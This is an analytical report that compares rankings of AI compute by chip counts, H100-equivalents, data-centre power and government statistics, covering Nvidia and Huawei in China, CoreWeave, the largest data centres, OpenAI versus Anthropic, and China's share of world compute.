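Nvidia still ranked first in China in 2025 by the market research firm IDC's count of accelerator cards, which Tom's Hardware used. Nvidia had 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million cards, or 55%, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. The same report lists 265,000 cards for T-Head, so Tom's Hardware's figure of 256,000 is apparently an error.

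Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei first in both chips and compute. For Nvidia, they include only official sales of its main AI chips, which in China meant the H20. The table compares IDC's count with Epoch AI's estimates, except for AMD, whose figures are from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

| Supplier in China, 2025 | IDC's count | Other estimate of chips | H100e |
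|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 533,000 (H20s to September) | 80,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 32,500 (China-specific chips, all years) | 21,500 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 110,000 | 29,000 |

Huawei's rated compute is more than six times that of Nvidia's official sales. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, and halving the 910C's weight would still leave Huawei with about 300,000. Smuggled Nvidia chips make the ranking less certain. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips in 2025 is 312,000 H100e, which would raise Nvidia's total to about 390,000. That is below Epoch AI's interval for Huawei, but the top of ChinaTalk's range would put Nvidia ahead.

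### Why IDC counts so many Nvidia cards

IDC and Epoch AI have similar counts for Huawei and Cambricon, but IDC's Nvidia count is four times Epoch AI's H20 count, and IDC's AMD count is about five times ChinaTalk's. The counts therefore differ mostly for American suppliers, which an error in IDC's overall method is unlikely to explain.

Timing could explain only part of the difference. IDC may count a card when a server reaches its buyer, which can be months after Nvidia records the sale, so some H20s sold in 2024 could appear in IDC's 2025 figures. But ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts all H20 sales since the chip's launch at about 1.5 million. Even if IDC counted all of them in 2025, its total would still include another 700,000 Nvidia cards.

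IDC's next report further weakens the timing explanation. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That implies about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025 and, unless IDC has revised its total for the year, about 1 million in the second half. But H20 deliveries had almost stopped by the third quarter. Although the US government reversed its April export ban in July, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering the chips. Most of the million cards IDC counted in the second half must therefore have been other models, unless they were H20s that distributors and server makers had held for months.

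Smuggled chips could explain part of the gap of about 1.7 million chips between IDC's count and Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk's median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 would be 312,000 if they were all H100s, or about 123,000 if they were all B200s. Smuggling at that level would explain less than a fifth of the gap.

The most likely explanation for the rest is that IDC includes the L40 and other cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI leaves out. Cambricon's figures weakly suggest that IDC's definition is broad. The company's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 7,200 of these were small chips for devices outside data centres. IDC's 116,000 is closer to the total than to the figure of about 110,000 for data-centre chips, though a difference of a few thousand could easily be an estimation error.

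Settling the question requires a breakdown of IDC's Nvidia figure by product. 凤凰网 notes that IDC didn't specify which products made up Nvidia's share in the first half of 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300.

Which company leads in compute also depends on that missing detail. If IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is right, Huawei was ahead in 2025 only if those cards averaged less than 0.24 H100e each. An H20 is worth 0.15 H100e. If the total included about 84,000 B200s or about 236,000 H100s, and the rest were H20s, Nvidia would have matched Huawei.

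In the first half of 2026, the two companies were much closer in IDC's count, with 34% of the market for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei. Huawei's 572,000 chips come to about 336,000 H100e at its average rating for 2026. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would provide twice as much compute if they were all H200s, which the US government had by then allowed it to sell, but only about 101,000 H100e if they were all H20s. The Associated Press reports that Huang had little success selling advanced chips in China, and a 2026 Tom's Hardware headline puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Nvidia could therefore be first by number of cards and a distant second by compute.

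### Ranking the Chinese designers

Huawei is far ahead of the other Chinese designers in every unit. In ChinaTalk's estimates of total sales to date, Huawei accounts for 51% of the chips from the ten Chinese companies with published specifications, and 77% of their compute. The ranking of the other companies changes with the unit.

| Designer | Chips | Rank by chips | H100e | Rank by H100e | H100e per chip |
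|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 1 | 701,000 | 1 | 0.56 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 2 | 70,500 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 3 | 25,800 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 4 | 44,000 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 5 | 26,600 | 4 | 0.17 |

Kunlunxin falls from third to fifth because its average chip is the weakest of the five. Its place behind Cambricon is fairly secure, since its chips would have to be 71% more powerful than ChinaTalk assumes to catch up. IDC's figures also put Cambricon ahead, because the two companies shipped the same number of cards in 2025 and, under the same assumptions about chip power, Cambricon's had twice the compute. Kunlunxin's place behind Hygon is not secure, because the order would reverse if Kunlunxin's chips were 3% more powerful than assumed.

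Epoch AI's newer estimates for Cambricon total 135,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, including about 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024. With these estimates, Cambricon would rank fifth by number of chips, behind Hygon, but still third by compute, with about 35,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out Cambricon's older models, which may partly explain why ChinaTalk's count is higher.

Cambricon's sales figures depend even more on what counts as a chip. The company sold about 39,000 units in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that roughly 14,000 of them were small chips priced at around 471 yuan (about $65). These made up more than a third of the units but about 0.5% of the revenue.

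The weights for all these companies rest on limited specifications. Epoch AI's weight of 0.26 for the Siyuan 590 is based on an 8-bit rating from a single article. Another published figure, 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would give 0.35 if compared with the H100's 16-bit rating, the method Epoch AI uses for the 910C. At that weight, Cambricon would still rank third, with about 59,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's chip count. ChinaTalk's figures imply exactly 0.15 H100e per chip for both T-Head and Moore Threads, a much smaller designer, which suggests that ChinaTalk assumed a rounded value.

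The latest ranking depends most on the weight given to T-Head's chips. In IDC's count for the first half of 2026, T-Head had 7% of the Chinese market (about 140,000 chips), Cambricon 5% (about 100,000), Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. At the weights above, Cambricon had more compute than T-Head, with about 26,000 H100e to T-Head's 21,000. T-Head would be ahead in compute too if its average chip were worth more than 0.19 H100e, and newer chips from either company could change the order.

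The smaller designers' totals are out of date. ChinaTalk counts 25,000 MetaX chips up to mid-2025, but IDC's figures imply about 66,000 in 2025 alone. At ChinaTalk's weight of 0.24 H100e per chip, those 66,000 would equal 16,000 H100e, slightly more than the 15,000 H100e from Kunlunxin's 116,000 cards.

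## Rankings from power capacity

All the rankings so far need an estimate of who received which chips. Power is easier to observe from outside, because satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment and some companies state their capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power. Epoch AI calculates that power from a site's chips where it knows their type and number, and from the cooling equipment where it doesn't. But the amount of compute per megawatt depends on the chips, so a ranking by power can differ from one by H100e.

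### Compute per megawatt

For a whole site, the relevant figure is IT power per chip rather than TDP:

H100e per megawatt = 1,000,000 × H100e per chip ÷ IT watts per chip

Epoch AI puts IT power per chip at 1,472 watts for the H100, 2,080 for the B200 and 2,258 for the B300, and estimates 871 watts for Amazon's Trainium2. The table adds rougher figures for five other chips. The TPU rows use Epoch AI's assumption that a TPU needs 1.74 times its TDP, as a B200 does. The A100 row adds 14% to the chip's share of a standard server's power, and the H20 row is based on the assumption that the chip sits in the same kind of server as an H100.

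| Chip | IT watts per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 660 | 1,400 |
| TPU v7 | 1,670 | 1,390 |
| B200 | 2,080 | 1,215 |
| B300 | 2,258 | 1,120 |
| Trainium2 | 871 | 754 |
| H100 | 1,472 | 680 |
| TPU v5e | 390 | 510 |
| A100 | 930 | 340 |
| H20 | 1,110 | 135 |

A megawatt of B200s has 1.8 times as much compute as a megawatt of H100s. A company with only H100s could therefore have 75% more power capacity than a company with only B200s and still have less compute.

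TDP alone would understate this difference because it excludes the power used by the rest of the server and the network. By TDP, the B200 delivers only about 1.5 times as much compute per watt as the H100. But the H100 chip itself accounts for 48% of the IT power needed to run it, compared with 58% for the B200.

The TPU figures are less certain than Nvidia's, since Google's servers may not need the same overhead. Google's whole fleet averages about 1,010 H100e per megawatt, because it still includes many v5e chips. That is close to the 945 Epoch AI uses for a typical mix of Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells at the end of 2025. Google and a company that relies on Nvidia would therefore usually rank in the same order by power as by compute.

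Huawei's chips provide much less compute per megawatt than Nvidia's B200s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. The same compute in B200s would need 67 megawatts. The campus's compute per megawatt is likely to fall as it grows. A building due in 2028 would add 135 megawatts of Ascend 950DTs but only about 37,000 H100e, or roughly 270 per megawatt. By then the campus would have 2.1 times its present power and 1.7 times its present compute.

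### CoreWeave in 2025

CoreWeave shows how far measurements in different units can diverge for a single company. It disclosed its power for both dates below but its number of GPUs only for 2024, so Epoch AI estimated the other 2025 figures.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (megawatts) | 360 | 850 | 2.4 times |
| GPUs | 250,000 | 497,000 | 2.0 times |
| H100e | about 249,000 | 781,000 | 3.1 times |
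| H100e per megawatt | about 690 | about 920 | 1.3 times |

CoreWeave added about as many GPUs in 2025 as it already had. The new GPUs needed 490 megawatts, compared with 360 for the old ones, and had more than twice the compute. A rival that tripled its fleet by buying only H100s would have grown faster than CoreWeave in chips and power, but slightly slower in H100e.

The estimate for 2025 starts from the previous year's figures. In 2024 CoreWeave added 290 megawatts and 197,000 GPUs, nearly all of them H100s or H200s, which gives the 1,472 watts per chip in the table above. For 2025, Epoch AI divided the megawatts that CoreWeave added each quarter among chip types in the proportions that Nvidia sold outside China. It assumed that the delay between a chip's sale and its first use fell from a quarter early in the year to about five weeks by the end.

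Epoch AI's 90% interval is only 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, but it doesn't allow for CoreWeave buying a different mix of chips from Nvidia's other customers. The total would be about 580,000 H100e if all 490 new megawatts had gone to H100s, and about 840,000 if they had all gone to B200s. CoreWeave's accounts support a figure well inside that range. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

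Another of Epoch AI's checks is weaker, because the close match it produced was probably a coincidence. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave would have had 734,000 H100e. But Abilene uses Blackwells, while half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers, so Abilene should have had clearly more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI's latest figures for the site imply about 1,240 H100e per megawatt.

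### The largest data centres

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed the same five sites as the largest by IT power and by compute, but in a different order.

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
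| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, ranks second by power and third by compute. Abilene has 21% less power than New Carlisle but 25% more compute, because New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips, which provide less compute per watt than Abilene's chips. New Carlisle has 53% more power than Prometheus but only 6% more compute.

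The swap is plausible but not certain, because the power figures are estimates. Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Abilene has 1.57 times as much compute per megawatt as New Carlisle, so the two swap places only if New Carlisle's true power capacity is between 1 and 1.57 times Abilene's. The estimated ratio is 1.26. If the errors at the two sites are independent and of this typical size, and the compute per megawatt figures are right, the chance that the swap is real is about 45%. If the errors are half as large, the chance is about 77%.

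The errors here are probably smaller than usual. According to the Financial Times, Oracle planned to buy 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. By Epoch AI's weights, these would provide 1.01 million H100e and need 832 megawatts, almost exactly the figures in the table. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates were at least 830 megawatts based on the chips, about 850 based on the cooling equipment and about 900 based on the power supply.

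The order also changes quickly. On 6 November, New Carlisle was the largest site by power, since Colossus 2 had only 946 megawatts. If Colossus 2 had the same compute per megawatt then as now, it already had about 1.1 million H100e, so New Carlisle was probably first by power but third by compute. Epoch AI dates the earlier records by compute, and on that measure first place changed hands five times between June 2025 and May 2026, among New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus.

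Even the choice between IT power and facility power can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site. The early November figures then become about 1,240 megawatts for New Carlisle and 1,320 for Colossus 2, which puts Colossus 2 first.

No Google site is among the top five, though Google owns more AI compute than any other company. In Epoch AI's records for the end of May 2026, 13 Google sites had about 1.6 million H100e in total, but the largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had only 310,000. Ranking sites by any unit favours companies that concentrate their chips in one place.

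### Labs that report gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time in gigawatts. Epoch AI converts those figures into H100e:

| End of year | OpenAI's power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 384,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 | 917 |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5 times in two years, while its compute grew about 17 times. A lab that had stopped growing in 2023 would have fallen much further behind OpenAI in compute than in power capacity.

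OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in power capacity at the end of 2025 depends on the OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. Both companies were preparing to go public when OpenAI argued in the memo that its infrastructure gave it a lasting lead (Quartz, 2026), so it had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic. But if the figure is right, OpenAI was also ahead in compute. To match OpenAI's compute with 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have needed about 1,245 H100e per megawatt, more than a fleet of only B200s would provide. Epoch AI finds that even if Trainium2s had taken only 20% of Anthropic's power, instead of about half, Anthropic's total would have been about 1.3 million H100e.

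Anthropic has since grown faster than OpenAI expected. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the memo predicted Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. In October, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post drawing on reporting by The Information, gave 5 gigawatts for 2026 and 9.5 for 2027.

OpenAI's best-known figure for 2026 measures contracted capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead* reports that the company has contracted 10 gigawatts in the United States, including 3 gigawatts signed within 90 days. Comparing this total with Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would make OpenAI look twice as large by counting data centres that may not open for years.

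OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of its operating capacity. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its power also tripled, it would have about 5.7 gigawatts at the end of the year, 14% more than Anthropic. That lead is small enough that a difference in chips could reverse it. Anthropic would have about 3.9 million H100e if its additional 3.6 gigawatts all went to Trainium2s, and about 6.2 million if they all went to TPU v7s. OpenAI would have about 6 million if everything it added were B300s. OpenAI is therefore more likely to be ahead in compute, but we can't determine the order from gigawatts alone.

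### Countries by data-centre electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures for countries. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. The table compares each region's share of that electricity with the share of AI compute that its companies owned.

| Region | Data-centre electricity, 2024 | AI compute owned, end of 2025 |
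|---|---|---|
| United States | 45% | at least 78% |
| China | 25% | just over 5% |
| Europe | 15% | no separate estimate |

The American compute share is the five hyperscalers' 71% plus the shares of CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of China's share by location is higher, at about 10% of compute since 2022.

The United States ranks ahead of China in both columns, but its lead is 1.8-fold in electricity and about 15-fold in compute. With the 10% figure for China, the lead in compute is about 8-fold. Each unit of Chinese data-centre electricity thus corresponds to between a quarter and an eighth as much AI compute as in the United States. Several causes contribute:

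H100e per unit of electricity ∝ AI's share of the electricity × H100e per megawatt ÷ (cooling and other overhead × utilisation)

Utilisation here means average power draw as a share of capacity.

China's less efficient chips account for a two- to threefold difference in compute per megawatt. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia has sold and Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends would together average about 300 H100e per megawatt, a third of the figure for a typical Nvidia mix outside China. Including smuggled Hoppers and Blackwells, which are as efficient as those in American data centres, would bring China's average closer to half that figure.

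The remaining factor of 2 to 2.6 probably comes mostly from servers that don't run AI. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* counts all the servers, storage, networking and cooling in a data centre, including those for websites and company databases. Most of that electricity has little to do with AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the chips it tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts before overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power is about twice its chips' TDP, which gives about 20 gigawatts. AI data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would be 12 to 16 gigawatts.

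All data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, an average of 55 gigawatts. AI chips and their overheads accounted for perhaps 22% to 29% of that, or less if many of the chips weren't yet running. The IEA's regional shares don't separate AI from other uses, but if AI hypothetically took 30% of data-centre electricity in the United States and 13% in China, that difference would explain the rest of the gap.

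Cooling uses about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data centre and over 30% in some smaller company-run ones. Even if all American data centres were at the low end and all Chinese ones at the high end, the difference would explain only a factor of 1.3.

Idle hardware would have the opposite effect. An idle chip uses less electricity but still counts in full in H100e. If Chinese companies used their chips less than American companies did, China's share of electricity would understate its share of installed compute, and the other causes would have to explain an even larger gap.

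The two columns also cover different dates, and the electricity figures are grouped by location while the compute figures are grouped by owner. American companies own many chips in Europe and Asia, so a ranking of compute by location would give the United States a smaller lead. The electricity shares are estimates from an IEA model based on server shipments, and the IEA says that even present consumption is quite uncertain.

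China is likely to gain on the United States in data-centre electricity use. The IEA projected in 2025 that Chinese data-centre consumption would rise by 170% between 2024 and 2030, and American consumption by 130%. China's share of the world total would rise from 25% to about 30%, while the American share would stay near 45%. China's share of compute could still fall over the same period. The 950DT building at Horinger would provide less than a quarter as much compute per megawatt as B300s do today, and Nvidia's newer chips are likely to widen the gap.

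### Planned and operating capacity

Ranking sites by the power expected at completion changes the order again. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest, with 2,263 megawatts expected in 2028, followed by New Carlisle with 1,925, OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico with 1,750 and Meta's Hyperion with 1,632. Colossus 2 drops from first to fifth, with 1,531. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, so this list is more cautious than one based on announcements.

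Differences between chips matter even more for future sites. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected 1.7 million H100e for New Carlisle in 2028 and 3.7 million for Hyperion. New Carlisle would have 18% more power than Hyperion but less than half the compute. Hyperion's total assumes about 2,270 H100e per megawatt, nearly twice what B200s provide, so it depends on chips that Meta hasn't yet installed.

Projections can also prove wrong within months. In the mid-2026 records, Prometheus was projected to reach 1 million H100e by October, but Epoch AI's late November figure is 770,000. OpenAI has rejected an expansion of its Texas site, paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

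The Gulf states' position depends heavily on whether a ranking includes planned sites. Stargate UAE had no operating compute in the mid-2026 records, and its first 250,000 H100e were projected for December 2026. The 2 million H100e planned for 2028 would exceed the present capacity of Colossus 2, so a list that mixed planned and operating sites could put Stargate UAE above every data centre now running. If the first 250,000 H100e were supplied by B300s, they would need about 220 megawatts, a third of what Prometheus has today.

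## Rankings from government statistics and national estimates

Electricity statistics don't separate AI from other computing, but several governments and research groups publish figures for AI compute. Their estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5% to 33%.

The highest estimates appear in CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a yearly "blue book" from a research institute under China's industry ministry. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives shares from an earlier Epoch AI count of large computing clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the newer estimate from customs and production data. The table also includes Epoch AI's ownership figures and ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute that Chinese users can reach.

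| Estimate | Date | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, AI servers only | 2023 | 43% | 33% | 1.3-fold |
| CAICT, all servers | 2023 | 41% | 31% | 1.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, large clusters | 2025 | about 70% | about 15% | about 5-fold |
| ChinaTalk, by user | end of 2025 | no estimate | about 14% | |
| Epoch AI, by location | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7-fold |
| Epoch AI, by owner | end of 2025 | at least 78% | just over 5% | about 15-fold |

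The United States ranks first in every estimate that covers both it and China, but the size of its lead varies more than tenfold. Most of the variation comes from the date of the estimate and which chips it counts as China's.

### China's official figures

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reports computing capacity in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS). China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives the ministry's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of AI compute. But according to a news report by 谷, IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute in 2024 at 725 EFLOPS, about eight times the ministry's figure.

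The number format accounts for nearly all of this gap. CAICT labels the ministry's total for the end of 2023 as FP32, while Tao labels an official AI figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 as FP16. The change in format seems to have come in early 2025, because Digital China Summit (2025) gives the ministry's AI figure for the first quarter as 748 EFLOPS, and China can't have added seven times its existing AI compute in three months.

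Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but the gap is larger on AI chips because they have special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on much slower ones. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit, a ratio of 16. The H20 is rated at 148 trillion and 44 trillion, a ratio of 3.4. A fleet that contains both kinds of chip could have a ratio of about 8.

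Chip counts also support reading IDC's figure as FP16. An H100 does 0.99 PFLOPS in that format, so 725 EFLOPS is about 733,000 H100e. Estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI put the Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and smuggled chips China had acquired by the end of 2024 at about 670,000 H100e, and chips from smaller Chinese makers would add to that. If IDC's figure were in ordinary 32-bit operations, it would equal almost 11 million H100s, more than the world had at the time.

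The number format also changes AI's measured share of China's computing capacity. With AI chips counted in FP32, AI made up 32% of the ministry's total at the end of 2024. Replacing the ministry's 90 EFLOPS for AI with IDC's 725 EFLOPS, while still counting ordinary servers in FP32, raises the share to 79%.

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025, a figure from China's National Data Administration. 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, confirms that the figure is in FP16. It therefore equals about 1.61 million H100e, or 8% of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide. An analyst who mistook it for an 8-bit figure would get half as many H100e.

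The ministry's 2026 figures come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) for March, TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) for June, and 周 and 赵's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026) for September. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports a different June figure, which came from the National Institute of Data Development. The conversions treat all four figures as FP16.

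| Date | Official body | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The two June figures differ by 10%, so mixing the two series distorts China's growth. The ministry's September 2026 figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. Comparing that with the data agencies' figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for December 2025 gives an increase of 536 EFLOPS in one quarter, more than in any quarter since. But if the agencies' count was already 10% higher than the ministry's in December, the ministry's figure would have been about 1,450 EFLOPS and the increase about 400, close to the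 quarterly average for 2026.

China's official total grew 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. The world total has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the world total continued to grow at that rate, China's 2.62 million H100e would be about 5% of it in September 2026, down from 8% nine months earlier.

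The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or about 9.9 million H100e. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone. China's compute would need to grow only about 37% a year to reach the target, so China could meet it while its world share fell sharply. But China may well pass the target early, since by September 2026 the ministry's count had almost reached the 2,782 EFLOPS that IDC (2025) forecast for 2028.

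### Why CAICT's share is so high

CAICT estimates each country's stock from server shipments:

compute = sum, over the last six years, of (servers shipped × average compute per server in that year)

CAICT uses six years because that is the usual service life of a server, according to its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). It leaves out personal computers and phones, and adds supercomputers separately. It measures ordinary servers in FP32 and AI servers in FP16, then converts the AI figures to FP32 before adding everything up.

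| 2023 | World (EFLOPS) | China (EFLOPS) | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | 497 | 140 | 28% | 36% |
| AI servers | 875 | 289 | 33% | 43% |
| Supercomputers | 25 | 5 | 20% | 54% |
| All | 1,397 | 435 | 31% | 41% |

CAICT's estimate of China's share is much higher than Epoch AI's. Including ordinary servers doesn't explain the gap, because leaving them out raises China's share from 31% to 33%. The conversion to FP32 doesn't explain it either if CAICT used the same conversion factor for every country, because the factor cancels out in a share.

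A year earlier, in 2022, including ordinary servers did change the ranking, moving China from first to second. According to the blue book, the United States was already ahead in total compute that year but overtook China in AI compute only in 2023. CAICT's growth rates imply that China had about 33% of all compute and about 39% of AI compute in 2022.

Most of the gap between CAICT's 33% and the estimates for 2025 comes from their different dates. At 3.3-fold a year, the world's AI compute grew about 11-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. China's grew only about 3.8-fold, from the 417 EFLOPS that IDC's growth rate implies for 2023 to the official figure of 1,590. That difference alone would cut a 33% share to about 12%.

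CAICT also counts many weak servers. Its 289 EFLOPS for China cover about 1.14 million AI servers, an average of 254 trillion FP32 operations per second each. The blue book doesn't state its conversion factor, but if CAICT halved the 16-bit ratings, the average server had about as much compute as 1.6 A100s. A standard AI training server holds eight. Many of the servers must have contained only one or two accelerators, or cheaper cards of the kind Epoch AI leaves out.

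### From 5% to 14% of the world

The gap between Epoch AI's ownership estimate and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is easier to explain because both use the same definition of an H100e. ChinaTalk adds up chips by how Chinese users obtained them. The last column shows each running total divided by 20 million H100e.

| Source of compute | H100e | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2.3% |
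| Huawei | 701,000 | 1,161,000 | 5.8% |
| Other Chinese designers | 203,000 | 1,364,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,816,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,842,000 | 14.2% |

The "just over 5%" from Epoch AI covers roughly the first two rows, because Huawei is the only Chinese designer in its ownership data.

The official total of 1.61 million H100e falls between ChinaTalk's totals for chips in China with and without smuggled chips. The government may be counting some smuggled chips, but its figure could also differ because it includes cheap Nvidia cards that ChinaTalk leaves out, or excludes chips that were still waiting for a data centre.

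China's share is much larger when measured in chips instead of H100e. The same sources imply that about 4.7 million accelerators had ended up in China, including 1.5 million H20s. That is about 22% of the world's accelerators, compared with 9% of the world's H100e.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100e, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. Using it in the table would raise the total inside China to about 2.02 million H100e, or 10% of the world total, the same share as in Epoch AI's customs-based estimate.

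Both smuggling estimates are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% range is 193,500 to 1.35 million H100e. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Trade statistics provide some independent evidence, but in dollars. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on B200 systems at $50,000 per chip, it bought 64,000 chips, or about 162,000 H100e. Chips shipped through Malaysia would then account for about a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

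#### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips account for the largest difference between the estimates, and ChinaTalk considers them the least certain part of its total. Its range is 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The largest item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Only a ranking by use counts those chips as Chinese.

A chip count can make these rentals look small. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide 38,000 H100e, as much as about 250,000 H20s. Tencent will pay $80,000 per chip, more than twice the price of a B200, because the contract also covers power, buildings and the provider's profit. It would still take 27 deals of this size to reach ChinaTalk's estimate.

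*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Chinese customers can't have rented more than that, but this upper limit is nearly nine times ChinaTalk's median, so it does little to narrow the range.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data abroad. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. This report supports counting rented chips in full when ranking by use.

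#### How certain the total is

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total, or 9% to 24% of the world total. These limits are almost exactly the sums of the four categories' low ends and high ends, which would be appropriate only if the four estimates were all too high or all too low together. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11% to 20%.

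A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors compared numbers only after finishing. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand estimate involves more guesswork and its author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

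The choice of definition changes where China would rank among the large American companies. Epoch AI's ownership estimate gives China as a whole about as much compute as Oracle. Adding chips from smaller makers and smuggled chips puts China clearly ahead of Oracle but behind Meta, which had 2.31 million H100e. Adding rented chips puts it third, behind Google and Microsoft and ahead of Meta and Amazon, although some of the rented chips also count towards their American owners' totals.

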